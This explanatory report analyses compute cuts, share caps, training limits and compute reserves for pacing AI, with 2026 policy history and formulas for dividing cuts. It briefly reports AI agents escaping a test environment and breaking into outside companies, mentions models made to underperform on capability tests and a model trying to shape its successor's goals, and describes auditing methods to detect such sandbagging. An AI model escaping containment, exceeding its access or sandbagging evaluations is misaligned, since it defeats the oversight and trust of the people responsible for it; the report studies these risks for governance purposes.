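# Proportional Cuts in AI Compute and Compute Reserves: Sharing the Burden and Verifying Compliance

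## What compute cuts and compute reserves are

A compute cut reduces the computing power that AI developers use, or just the part they use to make their models more capable. Developers can agree on a cut among themselves, or governments can order one. In a proportional cut, every party gives up the same percentage of its baseline, the amount it started with. A compute reserve is a stock of AI chips, or a guaranteed right to use chips, set aside for stated purposes under stated rules of release. Cuts are meant to slow AI development, while most reserves are meant to ensure that a government has computing power when it needs it. As of early December 2026, proportional cuts exist only as proposals.

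### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Most compute comes from specialised chips housed by the thousands in large data centers. Engineers call these chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors, and use the name loosely for rival designs too.

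The most basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP records how much calculation a training run took, whichever chips did it and however long they needed. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.)

A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips working for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours. The figure is fairly easy to collect, but an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. H100-equivalents correct for this by converting every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. If a developer has $n_i$ chips of type $i$, each with performance $r_i$, its fleet equals $\sum_i n_i r_i / r_{H100}$ H100-equivalents. For example, ten thousand H100s plus ten thousand chips that are 2.5 times as fast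 make 35,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second in a format common in training, so one H100-hour supplies at most about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, though real jobs get much less.

The performance figure is the weak point because the ratio between two chips depends on the job. One chip may be twice as fast as another at training but only slightly faster at answering customers' questions, so a party with an unusual fleet gains or loses depending on which job is used for the comparison. Mixed fleets already make this a practical problem. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan from the research group AI Futures Project, calls for each developer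 to publish the conversion ratios behind its totals.

### Where the compute goes

Developers train and improve a model, then run the finished version, and running it is called inference. A cut depends on the purpose of the work. Chips do much the same calculation when a company's researchers have a model write code for an experiment as when a customer asks it for a recipe, but only the first job helps build the next model.

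Dean and Larsen count training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, and the internal inference that supports these as capabilities R&D. Research counts as non-capabilities work, the category meant for safety research, only if it does very little to make models more capable, so a project that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities R&D. They admit that they have no crisp definition of the line between the two kinds of research and that there are many edge cases. External inference means running models for customers.

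Dean and Larsen give an example of a developer under no restriction. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% to serve customers, 4% for classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% for non-capabilities R&D, and it leaves 7% idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so Dean and Larsen count it toward capabilities, which brings that total to 66%.

According to the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share for serving customers was at most 44%. These figures measure dollars rather than GPU-hours, and the 66% includes both safety research and capabilities R&D, so it is less comparable to Dean and Larsen's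 figure than it appears. Still, the figures suggest that most of a leading developer's compute goes to research rather than to serving customers.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost without taking it from its owner. Large-scale training is also hard to hide, because it often takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. Chips can be counted, and their performance is known. A small number of firms dominate several stages of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. By early 2024, when the paper came out, governments were already making use of these facts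 by restricting chip sales to rival countries and paying for computing capacity at home.

The authors acknowledge that compute controls have weaknesses. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Some specialised models could be dangerous without being large. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, and a badly designed scheme could invade privacy or concentrate power.

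The claim that compute is easy to measure and verify is truer of the number of chips than of how they are used. An inspector can count racks, but deciding whether they are being used for safety research requires a judgment about purpose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) predicts that regulators will find this judgment very difficult, because companies know more than regulators do and because most research will probably serve both safety and other purposes.

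### Chips owned, chips running, chips moved

For a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 20% cut in the chips it owns means selling, scrapping or handing over 20,000 of them. An inspector can verify the cut by counting the chips that remain, and the developer can reverse it only by acquiring more. A 20% cut in the chips it runs means switching off 20,000 but keeping all 100,000. The developer loses less if the agreement lapses, but it can also cheat by switching the idle chips back on, so someone has to keep checking that they stay off.

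The developer could make either of these cuts without reducing its capabilities research. It could leave 66,000 chips on that work and take the whole loss out of the other 34,000 by serving fewer customers and dropping safety experiments.

Reallocation moves chips from one use to another, so it limits the research directly. If a rule caps capabilities work at 20% of a 100,000-chip fleet, that work falls from 66,000 chips to 20,000. The other chips can stay in use, many of them serving paying customers, but a verifier now has to know what the chips are being used for. The cap also grows with the fleet. If the fleet tripled to 300,000 chips, 20% would be 60,000, nearly as many as capabilities work used before the cap.

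The distinctions are less clear in extreme cases. The AI Futures Project describes a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only for external inference, leaving idle any chips that customers do not need. Frontier training would stop under this rule, though companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

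A percentage cut in compute also overstates how much progress a developer loses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. If each step took ten times the compute, halving a developer's supply would set it back about 0.3 of a step.

### Three meanings of "reserve"

A government may want emergency capacity, which is computing power it can call on for a sudden public need, such as modelling an epidemic or responding to a large cyberattack. Outside emergencies, the chips sit unused or do work that can stop at short notice. Such a reserve resembles a stock of oil, except that chips become outdated as newer ones are released.

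Dedicated government capacity for running frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, is different because its chips are in use every day. It lets the government avoid queuing behind commercial customers and perhaps keep its queries on machines it trusts.

"Compute reserve" can also refer to chips that developers withdraw from capabilities R&D under a slowdown agreement and either hold back or dedicate to safety work. The AI Futures Project comes closest to this by proposing a minimum share of compute for safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, which a company could use itself or donate to safety nonprofits. The company would have to publish the results and code unless an exception was approved. The reasoning is that a company has little to gain from secretly doing capabilities research on these chips if it must pay for all the compute and share what it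 learns with every competitor. However, the proposal requires companies to devote compute to safety research, rather than to store chips under rules for releasing them.

Ordinary idle chips are not a reserve in any of these senses, because no rule governs when or for whom they may run. The 7% in Dean and Larsen's example is made up of hardware such as spares, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started work.

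Anyone who wants to combine a compute cut with a compute reserve has to distinguish between the two. A government that joined a slowdown while buying chips to run frontier models would need to settle whether those chips count toward its baseline, because much of the hardware that runs models can also help train them.

### The political setting in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. It said that all the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Scientific American quoted a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe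 the call was genuine. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses "pacing" to mean intervening to delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and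 Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories left the mechanism open, as Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, so the statement is not evidence of support for compute cuts.

Policy groups later proposed mechanisms, including the AI Futures Project and researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed first setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and then, if AI crossed one, giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs.

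In September, Amodei went further than the July statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this does not mean halting training. It proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses would be easiest, joint testing of models would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. A deal to substantially limit the overall rate of development would be hardest, and a proportional compute cut between states would belong in this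 last category. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the plan for evaluators and agreed that progress should be slower than it could be. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would be writing the rules for everyone.

The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* noted that neither Xi nor Trump agreed to a slowdown when they met in Washington, and that the heads of Meta and Nvidia also resisted the idea.

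On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles call for developers to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, host evaluators inside the company, pace their work, and obey speed limits that keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research runs continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

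Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards.

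OpenAI proposes limiting AI capability, whereas a compute cut limits the computing power used to develop AI. A capability limit has the advantage of not loosening when algorithms improve, but it needs a trustworthy measure of capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

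Companies and the US government have adopted much more limited measures. In late September the leading US companies signed a voluntary 308-word White House accord to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams (AP, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no limit on compute. Amodei's legislation, OpenAI's capability thresholds and the AI Futures Project's compute shares remain proposals.

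## Choosing what to cut and by how much

A policy to slow AI through compute has to limit something specific. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism if no good one is ready. The proposals so far target four things: a developer's total chips, the share of its compute that goes to capabilities R&D, the size of any single training run, and the supply of new chips.

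### The four targets

A limit on total chips is the bluntest option. A developer can still shield its research by serving fewer customers, but a verifier needs to know very little about how the chips are used. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China had to pause together without preparation, each might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its GPUs, because it would be hard to make a subtler rule robust so quickly.

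A limit on the capabilities share slows experiments, data generation and frontier training while letting the developer earn money from the rest of its fleet, but it is harder to verify.

A limit on the size of single training runs stops the largest new models but doesn't affect customer service or most experiments, because these are small. It also doesn't cap the number of runs. A fleet of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of peak speed can perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in one draft treaty, in about seven hours. It could complete more than 1,200 runs of that size in a year without breaking the limit, and the researchers using it would learn something from each run.

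A limit on the supply of new chips slows the growth of compute but does not affect chips already in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas among the tools for a global "pause button". The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could intervene in chip supply through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Governments could enforce a quota without auditing anyone's research, but research already under way would continue at full speed, and hospitals and banks would compete with AI developers for the smaller supply of new chips.

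### A share or an amount

Chip fleets grow quickly, so how long a cut matters depends on its wording. If a developer whose fleet doubles every nine months gives up half its chips once and then keeps growing at the same rate, its fleet will be back to its old size in nine months.

A deeper drop in the capabilities share takes longer for fleet growth to offset. If the share falls from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and the fleet doubles every $T$ months, the amount of compute going to capabilities R&D returns to its original level after $T \log_2(s_0/s_1)$ months. For a fall from 64% to 15%, the ratio is about 4.3, so the return takes slightly more than two doublings, or about 19 months.

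The table follows such a developer from a starting fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The three right-hand columns give the chips on capabilities R&D.

| Months after the start | Whole fleet | No rule (64%) | Cap of 15% | Cap of 15,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 64,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 9 | 200,000 | 128,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 18 | 400,000 | 256,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 27 | 800,000 | 512,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |

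The two caps set the same limit on the day they start, but after 27 months the share cap allows eight times as much research compute as the fixed cap. The share cap still has an effect, since the developer always has less than a quarter of the research compute it would have had with no rule. But it lets research compute grow, so a government that believed it had frozen research at 15,000 chips would be badly wrong within a year.

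The share cap also changes a developer's incentives for buying chips. To add one research chip under a 15% cap, it has to add between six and seven chips in all and find customers for the others. A company with strong demand might do that and expand its fleet faster than it otherwise would have.

A doubling time of nine months is on the fast side. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, doubling in a little over ten months. At that rate, growth would undo the 64-to-15 cut in 21 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth, because investors are unsure of their returns and bigger projects take longer to build. If a doubling took 18 months, the same cut would last more than three years. A supply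 quota therefore works well alongside a share cap, because it limits growth in the total compute from which the share is calculated.

### The AI Futures Project's percentages

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project offered the US government four options, roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is the temporary pause on everything except external inference. The second would require each company to devote at least 70% of its compute to external inference and, eventually, at least 25% to published safety research. The third, an alternative to these minimums, would restrict which models can help with AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth and most ambitious would cap the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company.

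The inference minimum would slow progress on its own. The project adds the safety minimum to balance feasibility and safety. A friendly customer could get around the 70% by using its purchased inference to generate training data and sending the data back. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

The two minimums add up to 95%. Dean and Larsen's example developer normally has 7% of its compute idle, so it could not meet both if the percentages applied to every chip it owned. The percentages have to apply only to chips in use, and the drafters have to decide whether the classifiers that screen customers' requests count as serving customers.

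The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile from about the point they call Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. They disagree about whether to start it earlier, but they all support a moderate trial now. They think the most useful trial would be a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

The November plan by Dean and Larsen replaces minimums with a maximum on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, serving customers rises to 51%, and misuse classifiers and non-capabilities research get 11% each. A maximum is less prescriptive because the developer can use the freed chips for anything else or switch them off. But it doesn't guarantee that safety research gets any of them.

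### How much delay a cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term to mean a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates steeply. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable, such as the US–China agreement that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A.

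The project's forecasts are based on its AI Futures Model, a simulation in which capability depends on training compute and software efficiency (the capability a developer gets from each FLOP). Software improves through research, which needs both labour and compute for experiments. To test the August minimums, the project applied them once the simulation reached Automated Coder and assumed that the remaining 5% of compute went to capabilities R&D. It also assumed that spillover from published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so it effectively modelled a 10% capabilities share.

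A stripped-down version of such a model shows why a cut slows progress by less than its own size. Suppose software efficiency $S$ grows at a rate proportional to $C^{\alpha}/S^{\beta}$. Here $C$ is research compute, $\alpha$ measures how strongly research responds to compute, and $\beta$ measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Suppose also that training adds capability at a rate proportional to $C \times S$. If a rule divides $C$ by $k$ and compute then stays constant, progress at any given level of capability eventually becomes slower by a factor of

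$$N = k^{(\alpha+\beta)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, $N$ is smaller than $k$. The developer with fewer chips reaches each level of capability later, and the better software it accumulates in the extra time makes up for part of the loss. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a fall from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3 but makes progress only about three times slower. $N$ approaches 4.3 if ideas quickly become much harder to find, and drops to about 2 if they hardly become harder.

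A cruder check uses the gap between rival labs. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the top US labs' sixteenfold compute advantage over Chinese labs should give them a lead of about 13 months, before any copying. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of compute would set a lab back a little over three months, and the fall from 64% to 15% would set it back about seven. A gap between labs is an imperfect guide to how a cut would affect one lab, but seven months is close enough to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year to suggest that they have the order of magnitude right. Both delays are shorter than the 19 months research compute takes to recover, as one would expect if compute is only part of what drives progress.

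People disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion to delay. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If he is right, a cap would slow ordinary progress, and the case for it would rest more on the need for time to adapt than on avoiding a runaway process.

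Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also leave out a software-only explosion. They study the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that an AI system completes half the time. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, where spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, the horizon's growth rate must therefore be proportional to that of compute. If so, the choice of target matters a great deal. A supply quota that halved the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon for as long as it lasted, while a one-time drop in the capabilities share would set developers back and then let them advance at the old rate.

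### MIRI's training limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets fixed limits on training compute rather than proportional ones. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Runs between $10^{22}$ FLOP and the relevant threshold would need advance approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of oversight.

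Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they limit training FLOP, which can be estimated in advance. They set the main ceiling below the level at which they expect danger from mid-2025 algorithms, with some margin for improvement. That ceiling was already below the frontier at the time, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a ceiling below the existing maximum, because its limits forced the signatories to scrap dozens of warships.

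The lower limit on further training covers models that have already been released. Between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can stop people from using large amounts of compute to make them much stronger. The $10^{22}$ FLOP limit is meant to spare hobbyists, since a run of that size takes sixteen H100s about a week.

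Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and its technical body could authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but frontier development would stop. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. A 15% cap would not stop frontier development, because a company could comply with Dean and Larsen's plan and still train the most capable model in the world.

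### Whether better algorithms undo a cut

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would fit under MIRI's ceiling in a little over two years. A single invention can save much more. The same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A later post listed under Scher's name on LessWrong's *Compute Governance* page is titled "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". If that rate is right, the wait would be less than seven months.

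Algorithmic progress seems to undermine a share cap just as much. A fleet that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. If software gains add another threefold a year, the effective compute behind capabilities work grows more than sevenfold a year. That growth would take less than nine months to offset a cut in its share from 64% to 15%.

However, that calculation assumes researchers would keep finding improvements at the old rate with less than a quarter of their previous compute. Developers discover and test better algorithms by running experiments, which a cap on capabilities R&D covers but a limit on single training runs does not. This is the AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring the R&D cap, and it is why Scher and colleagues pair their training limits with a ban on research toward more capable general models. They say they dislike the ban, but argue that without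 it, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters until even ordinary home computers became dangerous.

It is also unclear how much good algorithms can improve small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help substantially only in large runs. In his made-up example, a technique saves 10% at $10^{20}$ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A developer limited to $10^{24}$ would miss some of that gain. Historical averages of algorithmic progress come from a period when training runs kept growing, so they may overstate how fast better algorithms erode a training limit. Davidson still thinks scale dependence does little to prevent an intelligence explosion, given how often AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

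Regulators can also tighten a limit as it becomes less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous record-holder. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

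Although a fixed limit loosens in one respect over time, it also becomes stricter by affecting more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A limit set at $10^{26}$ FLOP would at first affect a handful of leading companies, but would eventually affect a whole industry, including many developers well behind the frontier.

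### Overhangs in software and in chips

Lifland has another objection to limiting only training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while a rule blocks large runs, the improvements accumulate unused. When the rule ends or a regulator approves the next run, developers apply them all at once and capability jumps. Until then, a rival could steal them. Lifland concludes that pacing works much better when it also slows software progress.

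A share cap reduces this software overhang but builds up a chip overhang. In the table above, the developer has 60,000 chips on capabilities R&D after 18 months. If the agreement collapsed then and the company returned to its old 64% share, it would have 256,000.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* presses this point against the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion while the world keeps building data centers. The chips could help make AI safer, but if the deal broke down, they would make the explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that international agreements in particular can leave a lot of compute to be released if they collapse, so its plan includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It considers this less important for a domestic cap, which is fairly short-lived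 anyway.

The two overhangs create a tradeoff for the designer. Letting the fleet grow preserves revenue and keeps chips available for safety research, but it makes a collapse more dangerous. Limiting total chips or new supply reduces that danger but burdens every user of AI.

### Slowing the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant percentage cut gains most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, when extra time is least useful. Suppose that at full speed, progress from today's models to fully automated research would take twelve months, and progress from there to vastly superhuman AI would take two. A cap that makes progress three times slower would add 24 months to the first stretch and four to the second. But mistakes would be most dangerous during the second stretch, when AI systems would also be capable enough to help with safety research.

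In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof makes a similar complaint about pauses and prefers layered restrictions on R&D compute that change over time, plus a capability-based tax on deploying models. Lifland calls rules like these conditional pacing because their force depends on a measurement or assessment. The thresholds for automated research from the Institute for Progress (IFP) are one example. IFP's incentives would steer compute and staff toward spreading existing AI or toward safety work.

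Compared with the compute minimums, the project's rule on the age of research models would shift some of the delay to a later stage, allowing faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability. The rule would also have little effect if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

The project prefers the ceiling on assessed risk. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's level of access, would estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. The project's example is a cap of 1% per company per month. Three companies at that rate would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The project notes that this is enormous compared with the US aviation standard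 of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but it also gives the risk at full speed for comparison, which is 75%.

A ceiling on near-term risk rewards precautions that a compute cap does not. A company could keep working if it adopted a safer but much less efficient design. If it caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a compute cap would let the model keep working on fewer chips. But nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. A cap on compute shares is harder to abuse because it applies to every frontier company alike and a breach is closer to a matter of fact. A risk ceiling might also do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

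Slowing down early has some value too. If Chinese developers can steal or imitate American models soon after they appear, keeping those models less capable for longer leaves less to copy, and security can improve in the meantime. Officials and auditors would also get practice before the stakes rise.

A compromise is to keep the share rule but change the percentage as capability rises. Under the August proposal, the government would measure frontier models, including unreleased ones, with a broad index of test scores and adjust the minimums accordingly. This would move more of the slowdown to the later stage without requiring anyone to quantify existential risk. It would also give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by having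 AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

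## Dividing the cut between companies and countries

Halving the total compute behind frontier AI doesn't require halving every company's or country's compute. The AI Futures Project would apply the same percentages to every company, and Scher and colleagues would apply the same training limits to every country. But a uniform rule can remove most of one party's research compute and almost none of another's. Designers of a cut have to choose a formula for dividing it and a baseline to apply the formula to, and the baseline can matter more.

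### Four formulas

Suppose three developers hold 100, 50 and 10 units of compute, and an agreement halves their total from 160 to 80. In the table, $b_i$ is a developer's baseline, $B$ is the sum of the baselines, $T$ is the new total, and the last three columns give what each developer keeps.

| Formula | Allowance | Holder of 100 | Holder of 50 | Holder of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage | $b_i \times T/B$ | 50 | 25 | 5 |
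| Common ceiling | $\min(b_i, c)$ | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Smallest exempt | $b_i \times (T-E)/(B-E)$ | 46.7 | 23.3 | 10 |
| Negotiated ratio of 4:3:1 | $T \times r_i/\sum r$ | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The ceiling $c$ is set so that the allowances add up to 80. The smallest developer is already below it, so the other two split the remaining 70. In the third row, $E$ is the combined baseline of the exempt parties, and the other parties share what is left in proportion. In the last row, $r_i$ is whatever weight party $i$ can negotiate.

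An equal percentage cut preserves the ratios between developers, so the leader still has twice as much compute as its nearest rival. A common ceiling cuts the leader's compute by 65% and eliminates its lead. Exempting the smallest developer raises the cut for the other two only from 50% to 53%.

Exempting only small fleets creates a cliff. If the exemption covers developers with up to 10 units, one with 12 would drop to 5.6, well below a competitor that started with 10. The drafters can avoid this by exempting the first 10 units of every fleet and cutting only the rest. In the example, the developers would then keep 44.6, 25.4 and 10 units, and their order by size would stay the same.

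Companies can also try to avoid a cut by reorganising. felipecalerof, who proposes a common ceiling on each company's annual R&D compute, warns that firms could split to get around it. With a ceiling of 35 units, the largest developer, which has 100, could split into two companies of 50 and keep 70 units instead of 35. An equal 50% cut would leave it with 50 units whether or not it split. A ceiling or an exemption therefore needs a rule for adding up the holdings of related companies.

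felipecalerof would put a progressive tax on R&D compute below the ceiling, starting high enough to spare small firms. A company could earn a higher ceiling with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give a leader some way to recover what the ceiling takes, though it would also bring back the contested judgments about risk that make a compute rule attractive in the first place.

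The formulas give more surprising results when applied to real fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five US developers were using at the end of 2025, including for research, training and inference. The table shows the median estimates, in thousands of H100-equivalents, and the allowances each company would get if an agreement halved the five-company total.

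| Developer | End of 2025 | Equal percentage | Common ceiling | SpaceXAI exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 872 | 613 | 774 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 792 | 613 | 703 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 595 | 613 | 529 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 498 | 613 | 442 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 308 | 613 | 615 |

A common ceiling would make all five equal, at almost exactly SpaceXAI's current size. Exempting SpaceXAI would move it from fifth place to third without adding any chips. But the estimates are too rough to base an agreement on. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. Half of DeepMind's baseline could therefore be from 504,000 to 1.27 million, a wider range than the differences between the formulas.

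### Why a uniform share cap is not a proportional cut

A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D causes the largest proportional cut for the developer with the highest share. If a developer's share is $s$ and the cap is $c$, it loses a fraction $1 - c/s$ of its capabilities compute. Under a 15% cap, a developer that used 60% of its compute for capabilities R&D loses 75% of its capabilities compute, one that used 30% loses half, and one already at 15% loses nothing.

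OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. If all of that R&D counted as capabilities work, capping such work at 15% of a company's compute would cut OpenAI's R&D compute by 70%. A start-up with no product yet might use 90% of its compute for research, and the same cap would cut that by 83%. The start-up would also have trouble using the freed chips, because it has no customers to serve. It could rent them out, but that would shift its business away from research.

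A proportional cut in capabilities compute would treat these developers differently. If each had to give up 75%, the one that had spent 60% would again end up at 15%, but the one that had spent 30% would end up at 7.5%. So a proportional cut penalises a developer for having done less capabilities research beforehand, and a uniform cap does not. (A low share is not always a sign of caution, of course. The company may just have a lot of customers.)

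The uniform cap also has a practical advantage, since nobody has to establish what each company was doing before the rule began. A proportional cut in capabilities compute would tempt developers to label all their research as capabilities work until the baseline date, then relabel much of it as safety work. However, a uniform cap still allows large companies to do more capabilities research than small ones. For fleets of 100, 50 and 10 units, a 15% cap allows 15, 7.5 and 1.5 units of capabilities research.

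### Choosing the baseline

OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Halving the 2025 figure would leave it with 872,000, more than twice what it had a year earlier, while halving the 2024 figure would leave 193,000. Moving the baseline date by a year changes OpenAI's allowance by a factor of 4.5, more than most negotiators could gain by bargaining over the percentage.

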